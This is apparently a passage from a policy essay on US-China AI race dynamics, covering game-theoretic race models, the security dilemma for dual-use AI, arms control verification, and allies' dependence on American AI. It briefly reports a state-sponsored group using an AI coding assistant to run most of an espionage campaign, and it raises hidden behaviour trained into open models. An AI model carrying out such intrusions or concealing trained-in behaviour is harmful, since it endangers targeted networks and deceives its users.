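In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They too find that public knowledge of abilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when a small lead almost guarantees victory and the rivals are very hostile. When luck matters more, public knowledge is safer, because states that discover they are far apart in ability compete less, and states that discover they are evenly matched gain little by cutting corners.

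Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm secrecy can do with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues think honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented this buildup. But most of the growth came after the Americans knew they were ahead, so fear of falling behind can't be the whole explanation.

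Openness can also start a race. Before 1957 Eisenhower had attached little importance to launching a satellite quickly. Then the Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik, and he gave the delayed American programme new priority.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger, and find that both states then take less care. The earlier example of separate risks had the opposite result because a second racer added a whole new risk. In their model, the two states share responsibility for one risk, so each state's own care protects that state less than before.

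*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is less pessimistic about close races. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard avoids a risky technology until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up. In this model, states learn to use a technology more safely as they advance, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* ability only helps a team win.

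China's best models are a few months behind America's, which makes China a capable laggard. If Stafford and colleagues are right, export controls that keep China slightly behind could make it more reckless when relations are bad enough. Controls that kept it hopelessly behind would not have this effect, but the gap has been steady in recent years, which suggests that the current controls are not holding China that far back.

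### What anyone has measured

Most of the values in these models are guesses:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Capability gap | Measured for today's models, but nobody knows how far either country is from superintelligence |
| Winner's advantage | Assumed |
| Chance of catastrophe | Expert opinion |
| Cost of catastrophe compared with defeat | Assumed |
| Technological uncertainty | Assumed |
| Speed gained by taking risks | Assumed |
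| How people react to danger and to falling behind | An experiment with 338 people |

Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. The surveys did not compare a hasty project with a careful one, and the model depends on that comparison. Any figure from 5 to 30 per cent would be about as defensible as 15. At 5 per cent, the base case is an assurance game only for values of C from 2.9 to 5.2, a much narrower range than at 15 per cent.

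*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which players competed in pairs. In each round, they could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often people played unsafely. They were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had, and apparently when they were behind. However, the researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and the evidence about falling behind is weaker.

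If governments behave like these players, greater danger will slow them less than Roussel and colleagues expect. But each player risked only its own winnings, so we can learn little from the experiment about a catastrophe that would hit both sides.

### What if officials dread defeat more than catastrophe?

Armstrong and colleagues exclude teams hostile enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Emery-Xu and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues likewise assume that defeat is never worse than catastrophe. Real officials may see it differently. Hegseth's memorandum put speed ahead of alignment, and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" We cannot tell from these remarks what risk of extinction either man would accept. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and one of them, Arthur Compton,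 thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

An official who thinks catastrophe is worse than defeat can still prefer a risk of catastrophe to certain defeat. If the official would accept up to a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into victory, C is 4. In the base case for equal states, that official is in an assurance game and should still pause if the rival is sure to pause. The objection is much stronger if the official thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe. C is then 0, and racing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

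Yet the government in Katzke and Futerman's example also considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, and it would hold back if it were sure that China would too. The results differ because restraint means different things in the two models. In the example, if both states hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and so nobody is defeated. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, somebody wins even after both pause, and if the two states are equal, each has a 50 per cent chance of losing. Officials who fear defeat most therefore have good reason to reject a careful race, but they might accept a ban if they were very sure it would hold.

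### What a better-informed government would do

Greater situational awareness could push a government towards racing or towards restraint. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equal states that put the winner's advantage (W) at 0.7 and the cost of losing control (C) at 1 are in an assurance game. If both become convinced that the winner takes everything, W rises to 1 and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they also come to think losing control would be twice as bad, C rises to 2 and they are back in an assurance game.

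Katzke and Futerman expect the two estimates to rise together, because a system powerful enough to defeat every rival would also be very dangerous to lose control of. That is logical, but governments may not learn about the prize and the danger at the same time. Testers can show a minister within days that a model can break into networks, but nobody can run a comparable test of whether people could control a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Governments will probably learn about the prize first, which may make them more eager to race than if they had learned about neither.

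Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. They think leaders increasingly recognize the danger, and cite opinion polls, researchers' warnings and the safety institutes that governments began setting up in 2023. This is good evidence that researchers and voters are worried, but weaker evidence about the officials who decide how fast to go, and Hegseth's memorandum came later.

Even a government that fully understands the danger may speed up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "saviour premium", a government's extra reason to go first if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 per cent chance. It would then expect going first to cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that reduction matters more the worse the catastrophe would be. Both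 governments can reason this way, though at most one of them can be right about whose system is safer.

Fear of the rival can also make a state deploy a system that it expects to do it more harm than good. The same paper calls the conditions for this the "suicide region". Suppose a system costs 4 to deploy and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first state to deploy it gains 20 and the other gains nothing. If it is unsafe, each state loses 100. Going first is then worth 16 − 20 − 4 = −8 on average, and letting the rival go first is worth −20, so both states hurry to deploy. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar result for companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. If the market is large enough, companies race towards AGI even though they expect to lose by reaching it.

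If neither state deployed the system, each would get 0, which is better than −8. With that outcome included, this is another assurance game. *Strategic Preemption* leaves it out because it treats the race as already under way, and predicts that the states would keep racing even after smaller disasters along the way. That follows only if each state is convinced the other will go ahead regardless. A government in this position needs to learn about its rival more than about the technology. Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, later said he would have done nothing to support it if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

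## Why does dual-use AI make a rival's intentions hard to read?

A government that wants to know whether its rival would hold back has to work out why the rival is arming. A state that is merely afraid may build exactly the same things as one that wants to expand. But the frightened state will slow down if it can do so safely, while the expansionist one will see the other side's restraint as an opportunity.

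Jervis illustrated the problem with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended. Householders rarely have this problem, because they can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbors.

In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he split into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If it takes 50 cents and one state adds $100 million to its forces, its rival needs to add only $50 million, the first state then adds $25 million, and the build-up dies out at about $200 million. If it takes $1.50, every round is larger than the last. The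 second question is whether striking first gives an advantage. If it does, a crisis can start a war that neither side wanted.

It also matters whether forces that protect a state look different from forces that can attack. If they do, peaceful states can recognize each other by the weapons they acquire, an aggressor's buildup gives warning, and governments can agree to ban offensive weapons. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought the distinction hopeless, because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis was less pessimistic, because a fort cannot cross a border and weapons that depend on surprise are almost always for attacking.

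Together these give four combinations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | A milder dilemma: forts backed by mobile armies, as in most of history |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible: missile submarines that an enemy can find | Doubly stable: missile submarines that an enemy cannot find |

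A mistaken belief about whether attack or defense has the advantage can do as much harm as the technology itself. Before 1914, Bismarck's quick victories had convinced statesmen that the attacker usually won, so armies planned to move first. But trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis thought Europe would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their own weapons, since Germany and France could both have fortified their borders.

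Jervis reasoned that Cold War submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not be used to hunt other submarines, so they served mainly for retaliation. A state that wanted to disarm its enemy needed anti-submarine weapons, which look quite different from those missiles. Stability depended on how well the anti-submarine weapons worked.

### What an outsider can see

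Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that a new military technology can leave rivals unsure how powerful it will become or how others will use it. In the 1930s the major powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanized artillery could do, but not how Germany would use them. He wrote that with AI, they know neither how powerful the technology will become nor how others will use it.

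Satellite photographs can show a data centre's building, power lines and cooling equipment, but not what its chips are computing. The same chips can train a customer-service chatbot or a model that breaks into networks. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote that part of their article, but the point is correct. They also recount a case that Anthropic made public in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, a programming assistant, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and got into roughly four of them.

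A model that finds software flaws reveals even less about its owner's intentions, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can patch it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need AI agents able to carry out attacks, to find their own weaknesses before an enemy does. A peaceful government that takes this advice will have the same kind of agents as an aggressor. In July 2026 Futurescot reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was launching a "Cyber Shield", which would use frontier models to detect and respond to attacks on national infrastructure. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also spies on foreign networks. Russia cannot check whether Britain is also using these models to look for ways into Russian infrastructure.

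A drone autopilot that recognizes a shape and steers towards it can deliver a parcel to a landing pad or explosives to a truck. Its purpose depends on the payload and the target, and an operator can change both quickly.

Outsiders can still learn something from evidence other than the software itself, such as warhead stocks, training exercises and orders to commanders. Meserole suggested that armed forces demonstrate new tactics publicly, as China's navy did when it tested more than 50 drones together. Such a demonstration makes it clearer how a state would fight, but gives little evidence of whether it intends to start the fight.

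### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

One reason to think AI favours attackers in cyberspace is that software flaws are repaired slowly. Before any general release of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic gave it to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, and more patches were on the way. But until users install a patch, anyone with a similar model can find and use the same flaw.

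Attackers can also tolerate mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI security tools are hard to adopt where reliability is essential, because there are no standard ways to check their quality. A power company can't install a tool that occasionally shuts down the grid, but an attacker whose tool fails can try again. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* points out that AI also makes it worthwhile to attack obscure systems that used to take too much human effort. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that the spread of AI tools will give more states and other groups the means to break into networks.

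Defenders have one great advantage because a repair works against every attacker at once. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Companies that own their code can fix flaws quickly even with weaker models. They used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Anthropic, which sells the tool they used.

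*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites an experiment that set AI agents against each other in 23 contests. The defending agents patched 54.3 per cent of the flaws, while the attacking agents gained initial access 28.3 per cent of the time. The difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep their services running and stop every intrusion. Real defenders have to do both, so the experiment suggests that attackers and defenders are roughly equal.

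Much of the disagreement is about time. Suppose defenders get a model L months before attackers have one as good, and need t months to find a flaw, write the patch and get it installed. Attackers then have t − L months to exploit the flaw, or none if L is larger than t. AISI's estimates put L at roughly four to seven months for attackers who depend on open-weight models. A browser that updates itself within weeks is therefore protected from those attackers against the flaws its makers have found, but an industrial controller that its owner replaces every ten years remains exposed.

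L can also be negative. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes countries whose adversaries attack them with frontier models, while their own defenders can't get equivalent models because of price, infrastructure or another state's export decision. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, thought AI's long-term effect on software security could be positive if suppliers use AI tools on their own products. Whether that helps a given country depends on how quickly the resulting fixes reach it.

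Since offensive and defensive models look alike, AI hacking belongs in the top row of Jervis's table. A country that patches quickly faces the milder dilemma in that row, while a country with old, neglected systems faces the doubly dangerous one and will find it hard to believe that anyone else's flaw-finding model is harmless.

It is less clear whether AI gives states an advantage in striking first. A government that has secretly collected flaws in a rival's networks loses the use of them as the rival fixes them, so in a crisis it may want to attack while they still work. But a cyberattack that blacks out a city doesn't stop the victim's hackers from retaliating, because they may be working from somewhere else. The incentive to strike first is therefore weaker than when a first strike could destroy a rival's nuclear missiles, unless the cyberattack can reach the systems that command the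 rival's forces.

### The dead zone for arms control

Jervis was interested in telling offence from defence. In *Dual-Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it has spread through the armed forces and the economy. If military and civilian versions look alike, an arms control agreement needs closer monitoring to catch cheating. If the technology is widespread, close monitoring also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

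They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as vehicles for weapons:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits on numbers, at first without inspections | Warships: limits that states could check by spying |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: hardly any limits |

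Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell a dead zone. Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

A technology can move from one cell to another. In 1964 American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. By the late 1960s the missiles were going into underground silos while space rockets still stood on open pads, and the Americans could drop that demand. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell from weapons. In the 1978 and 1979 talks on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it.

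Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because any sign of a system's purpose would be hidden in its code, and AI will be part of so many other systems that governments will refuse inspections. They did not test this forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied. They deliberately left out technologies that only improve other weapons, because states have less to gain from limiting them.

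The forecast fits finished models well, because a state can copy one and run it in many ordinary buildings, and nobody outside can tell a military copy from a civilian one. It fits the training of frontier models less well, because that takes enormous data centres, which are few and conspicuous. Stargate, an American plan for such centres announced in January 2025, was priced at $500 billion, although Dodge and Hochberg say that actual spending lagged well behind. Frontier training is therefore more like nuclear technology, where purpose is hard to judge but the number of places to look is limited.

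An agreement could also limit all very large training runs, whatever their purpose, so nobody would have to separate military from civilian use. But governments would have to give up civilian benefits too, which is a major sacrifice with a technology that has so many uses. The agreement would also weaken over time if developers learned to train equally dangerous models on fewer chips. So Vaynman and Volpe are probably right about limits on how states use AI, but too pessimistic about limits on the largest training runs, at least while dangerous models require runs that large.

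### When inspection helps the inspector attack

Even when a building is visible from outside, inspectors have to go inside to check what it is used for. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for that rarity, is incomplete. A state could prove that it was keeping an agreement by letting the other side look anywhere, at trivial cost compared with an arms race, yet states seldom do this, and fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why.

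In their model, state B promises not to build a weapon and state A watches. B can try to build it secretly at a cost of k, with a probability λ of success in each period. A notices a successful attempt anyway, and notices an unsuccessful one with probability τ, which measures how good the monitoring is. G is what B would gain by having the weapon, compared with what it gets if the deal collapses. S is what the deal saves both states, and so the most that A can offer B for keeping it. If we ignore the fact that later gains count for less, B keeps its promise when

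[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the chance that A finds out, multiplied by what B then loses, and the right side is what B expects to gain by cheating. With λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 35 and k = 1, monitoring must catch at least half of the unsuccessful attempts (τ = 0.5).

Suppose spies and satellites would catch only 30 per cent of cheating, so A needs inspectors. The inspectors will also learn things that would help A in a war. If what they learn would tempt A to attack only when τ is above 0.7, the two states can agree on any level of monitoring between 0.5 and 0.7. If the temptation starts at 0.4, no level satisfies both, even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that without this temptation, the states could always find a workable deal, however much B might gain by cheating.

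Iraq is their most striking case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office that ran his personal security, which had also been in charge of hiding the programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, so inspections of these sites could have cleared him but could also have helped his enemies kill him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

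Coe and Vaynman don't discuss AI, but the problem they describe could easily arise with it. Suppose the United States and China agree not to train hacking models beyond some level, and Chinese inspectors come to a military data centre in Virginia. To be sure what the chips are doing, they would want to see the training records and perhaps test the model itself. But a model's weights are a file, which is easier to steal than a missile, and a copy would give China the capability that the agreement was meant to limit. Tests could also show China which of its systems the model can break into, and so which ones to patch. Even a walk around the building would reveal where its power and cooling come from, which would help a saboteur. American officials would therefore have good reason to refuse, and their refusal would give China good reason to wonder what they were hiding. The worry about theft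 is realistic, since experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* (2026) consistently reported that foreign states were targeting American AI.

How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easier at civilian sites with few military secrets. The Pentagon has requested $46 billion for its own AI computing. If Congress funds the request, more AI work would take place at military sites, which would make a future agreement harder to verify. China's policy of military-civil fusion has a similar effect.

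The superpowers got around this problem in the 1980s. Their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles covered only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by detecting the neutrons they gave off, which did not reveal how the permitted missile worked. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, object that AI has no comparable physical measurement, since no test of a model's inner workings would convince all the experts that it was harmless. This is a serious obstacle to an agreement about what models can do, but less of an obstacle to one that limits computing power, which leaves physical traces in chips and electricity.

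### Fear or ambition?

The argument so far assumes that the rival would stop racing if it felt safe. Dodge and Hochberg think China would not. They write that Beijing wants a different world order and is planning an invasion of Taiwan. They also expect that China would sign an AI treaty only to break it, while American courts would make the United States comply. As a precedent, they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and did not punish. They advise the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, tools and talent.

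If they are right about China, reassurance fails, because China would rather race alone than have both sides hold back. But part of their evidence fits a frightened state equally well. They say that China favours arms control because it is behind and wants to slow the leader down. A state that was behind and feared the leader would want that too.

Coe and Vaynman's conclusion also depends on cheating being hard to see. They argue that with good enough monitoring, it makes no difference whether a rival is expansionist, because the other side would catch it cheating and respond before it gained much. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s held back competition in large warships for over a decade, even among rivals, because nobody could build a battleship in secret. A government can make a deal on AI without judging its rival's motives only where the AI is as easy to see as a battleship.

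An action is evidence of motive only if fearful and expansionist states would take it at different rates. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be either. If 95 per cent of each kind would build a giant data centre, the government learns nothing about its rival's motive from seeing one. If 60 per cent of fearful states but only 20 per cent of expansionist ones would take some other action, seeing it raises the chance that the rival is fearful from 50 to 75 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that dual-use technology is poor evidence because both kinds of state are likely to build it. Jervis suggests where to find better evidence.

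States become suspicious when a rival gets something it doesn't need for defence. In 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it needed more weapons. Nobody knows how much AI a state needs for defence, but its choice of targets can reveal something about its intentions. A state that searches for flaws in software its own people use may well be protecting them. If it collects flaws in controllers used only in its rival's power stations, defence is an unlikely reason.

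A peaceful state can also show its intentions by giving up something that an aggressor would want to keep. Jervis's example was anti-submarine research, which a state could drop to show that it did not intend to disarm its enemy. The nearest equivalent in AI is to report software flaws to the makers instead of saving them for an attack. Each patch deprives the finder of a weapon, so frequent reports of valuable flaws are some evidence of good intentions, but they are far from proof because outsiders can't tell how many flaws a government keeps.

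A government may learn most about a rival's intentions by making a small concession that it can take back. Jervis expected an insecure state to reduce its arms if others conciliated it and to respond in kind if they confronted it. An expansionist state would accept the concession and carry on as before. But a patient expansionist state might behave well while the stakes were low and wait for a better chance, so good behaviour after a minor concession justifies only a slightly larger one.

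It is hard to infer a state's intentions from either its defences or its offensive weapons. Aggressive states also build defences. Hitler built forts, and in 1936 his foreign minister predicted that Central European countries would rethink their policies once France could no longer march into Germany. Similarly, a country that makes its own networks impregnable can attack others with less fear of retaliation. But a peaceful state may need offensive weapons if defence is too expensive, if it might have to retake lost territory, or if it has promised to help an ally.

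Jervis warned that governments underestimate how threatening they look to others. Americans may read Hegseth's memorandum as an attempt to shake up a slow bureaucracy, but a Chinese official who applied Chamberlain's question to it might well decide that the United States was the expansionist power.

A state can also act from both fear and ambition. China's drive to make its own chips fits either motive, since a frightened state and an ambitious one would both want to stop depending on a rival. Beijing could be determined to take Taiwan and also be afraid of an American superintelligence. In that case, concessions over Taiwan would encourage it, but an agreement to limit the most dangerous training runs might still hold.

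## Why might a less reliable leading power push others towards self-reliance?

Most governments buy AI from the United States, China or both, rather than trying to overtake them. America's allies also depend on the United States for military protection. Whether these governments keep buying AI or start building their own depends partly on how much they trust the supplier. Scholars have debated a similar question for fifty years, mostly in relation to trade and money. Hegemonic stability theory holds that an open and orderly international system depends on one dominant state, or hegemon, that is able and willing to uphold it.

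### What the dominant state supplies

The theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression*, first published in 1973 and later revised, the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump was so deep and long because no country took charge of the world economy. He thought a leading country had to keep a market open for goods that nobody else would buy, keep lending abroad in bad times, keep exchange rates fairly stable, coordinate economic policies and provide emergency loans in a panic. Britain had become too weak to do all this, and the United States was unwilling.

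Kindleberger thought a single country had to keep the world economy stable because every country benefits from stability, including those that do nothing to maintain it. The article *Hegemonic stability theory* explains that small and medium-sized countries are therefore tempted to free-ride, pursuing their own interests and hoping that others will maintain stability. Only a hegemon has enough power, and gains enough from stability, to provide it alone.

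Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, explained why a dominant state would want open trade and why others would accept it. Trade usually makes up a smaller part of a large country's economy, so the country would suffer less than its partners if trade stopped and can win concessions by threatening to stop it. Small countries accept open trade because it makes them much richer, and they would have little political power either way. Medium-sized countries need further inducements, such as access to the dominant state's market. After 1945, American military protection gave the other industrial countries "an overwhelming incentive" to join an open system.

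In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin (1981) applied similar reasoning to security. He described a hegemon as providing protection and secure property rights in exchange for revenue. Other states accept its leadership because it won the last great war and can enforce its will, because they benefit from the order it maintains, or because they share its values. He thought the last two reasons were usually weak.

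Gilpin also expected every hegemon to decline. The cost of dominance tends to grow faster than the means to pay for it, while other countries learn the techniques that made the leader strong. Eventually a rising state wants to change rules that no longer reflect its power, and the usual result has been war. A declining leader can instead cut its commitments, but its allies may then see it as weak and seek terms with the rising power. In the years before 1914, Britain did this successfully by making concessions to the United States, which became a lasting friend. Gilpin offered these ideas as generalizations from history and had not tested them scientifically, so they are weak grounds for predicting a war between the United States and China.

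### Does order need a hegemon?

Krasner compared his theory with six periods of trade history, and *Problematic Lucidity* (2011) concludes that only three support his main claim. In those three, trade opened up as Britain rose in the nineteenth century, closed modestly as Britain began to decline after 1880, and opened again under American leadership after 1945. But Britain kept free trade long after its decline had begun, and the United States raised tariffs in 1922 and 1930, when it was already the strongest economy.

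Krasner attributed the failures to domestic politics. American industries had been protected for a century and had easy access to the congressional committees that set tariffs. In Britain, bankers and exporters who had prospered under free trade resisted any change. Both countries adopted policies that matched their new positions only after decades and a severe crisis. A country's power is therefore a poor guide to what it will do for others in any particular decade.

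A hegemon can also coerce, so weaker states may put up with an order they would not have chosen. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one, and Krasner's history contains examples of both. Britain opened its market to foreign grain but also forced India into the world economy. The United States supported the framework for cutting tariffs after 1945, and used its economic leverage over Britain to end the trade preferences Britain gave its empire.

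Snidal's larger objection was that both versions assume states cannot act together. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping trade open costs 12 a year. A hegemon that gains 15 from open trade will pay the full amount. If it declines until it gains only 6, it will no longer pay alone. But if two other countries have grown until they also gain 6 each, the three can pay 4 each and all gain more than they pay. A small group could therefore replace a hegemon. In Snidal's models, a hegemon's decline can even leave states better off as a whole, with the benefits divided more fairly.

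However, a group has to get its members to contribute. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that great powers can stabilize the world together only if they have an institution to shape their behaviour, because without one they lack trust and good information and are tempted to break their promises.

Keohane (1984) argued in *After Hegemony* that existing institutions could sustain much of the cooperation that a hegemon had supported. International rules and organizations are easier to maintain than to create, he thought, so the ones a hegemon helped to build may outlast its dominance. He also thought states could create new ones without a hegemon if their shared interests were strong enough. This is less reassuring for AI than for trade, because AI has so few international institutions to maintain. British and American government testers have jointly assessed a Chinese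 model, which is a start, but joint testing gives neither country any claim on the other's chips or models.

### Why AI is easy to withhold

Snidal pointed out that the theory applies only to public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay. Access to American AI is not a public good, because a company can block every account in one country while serving the rest of the world, and a chip sold to one buyer is not available to another. Open-weight models are closer to public goods, because the developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. A government that buys American AI is more like a customer with very few other suppliers than a free-rider.

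In 2019, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a danger they called "weaponized interdependence". Many international networks run through a few central hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks.

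American companies control most of the world's AI computing power, and many foreign organizations can reach the best models only through these companies' servers. If Washington ordered a cut-off, a foreign ministry could lose its model the same day. A halt to chip sales would hurt more slowly, because the chips a country already owns would keep working. Military reliance can be more serious, because an army that lost a tool during an offensive could not wait for a replacement. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, describes one such tool, software from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone footage and Russian soldiers' social media posts into a picture of the battlefield.

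Some hubs are in allied countries. Washington had enough influence to keep Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips from Chinese buyers, but it needed Dutch and Taiwanese companies to comply, so the allies have some leverage too. Späth finds near-monopolies at every level of the AI supply chain and concludes that no country except the United States and China can realistically control all of them. Other governments can only choose whom to depend on and try to negotiate the terms.

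*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares a country that relies on foreign AI to an air force that flies from another country's airfield and could lose access to it. The paper proposes measuring self-reliance partly as the share of a country's AI computing power that it controls itself. The measure is useful, but trying to maximize it could harm a country. If a country controls 3 units of computing power and rents 7 from abroad, its score is 30 per cent. Cancelling the rental would raise the score to 100 per cent but leave the country with 3 units instead of 10.

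### Unable or unwilling?

A leading power can fail its allies because it can no longer help them or because it no longer wants to. *The World in Depression, a Money View* (2015) quotes Kindleberger's judgement that, as the slump took hold, Britain "could not" steady the world economy and America "would not". Keohane made the same distinction about America in the early 1980s. Its share of the world's resources had shrunk since the 1950s, and it had become less willing to define its interests in ways that suited Europe and Japan.

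If the leader is losing capability, its products gradually fall behind and allies have time to look elsewhere. They may turn to the rising power, as Gilpin expected. The leader's threats also become weaker because it has less to withhold. Allies have a stronger reason to build a substitute in advance when the leader is still capable but unwilling, because nobody else offers anything as good and the supply may stop without warning.

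The United States remains a capable supplier of AI, but its allies find its terms hard to predict. Its best models are still several months ahead of China's, and its lead in computing power is far larger. Its willingness to supply others is more doubtful, especially since it cut off access to some of its AI in June 2026. Yet Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China shows that his government will supply even a rival when it sees an advantage.

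Unpredictable access can be as bad for planning as refusal, because building data centres and training engineers takes years, while a president can change policy in a day. A country's willingness to lead can also depend on a few people. In Kindleberger's account, Roosevelt refused to lead the World Economic Conference of 1933 after nationalists won a struggle among his advisers. A friendlier American president could restore access quickly, but an ally would still have to consider that a later president might withdraw it.

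The US government argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A foreign defence ministry that uses an American model has more reason to worry, because both the company and the US government could interfere with it.

American leaders also have a defensible reason to be less generous. Krasner noted that unless a leading economy keeps its technological lead, openness can eventually harm it by giving competitors the knowledge to build their own industries. Distillation makes this problem acute because it helps competitors copy a leader's models. Elbaum's proposal to give the US military exclusive access to new models for a time would slow the copying, but allies would also have to wait for those models.

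### When does it pay to build?

An invented example shows how unreliability changes an ally's decision. Suppose that maintaining its own AI costs a country 10 a year more than buying American AI, and that a cut-off would cost it 100 in the year it happened. If p is the yearly chance of a cut-off, relying on the United States costs 100p on average. Building is cheaper when

100p > 10, or p > 10 per cent.

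If the chance of a cut-off rises from 2 to 15 per cent, the expected loss from relying on America rises from 2 to 15, and building becomes the better choice even though America's models are as good as ever. A government that especially fears a cut-off during a war may build even when the chance is below 10 per cent, much as people buy fire insurance that costs more than their average loss.

The threshold depends on what the country could use instead. If it could switch to an open-weight model and limit the damage to 40, building would be worthwhile only above 25 per cent. Späth thinks most countries are wrong to compete at the frontier, partly because they can use open models instead. In the past, these have caught up with the best models within months, and he thinks they are good enough for most strategic purposes. But he warns that this may change if companies get better at preventing copying.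 Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and while a downloaded copy protects a country from a cut-off, it does not protect it from faults or hidden behaviour that the developer may have trained into the model.

A home-built model also gives only partial protection. If the country still needed American chips and its own system prevented only half the loss, building would save 50p rather than 100p, and the threshold would be 20 per cent.

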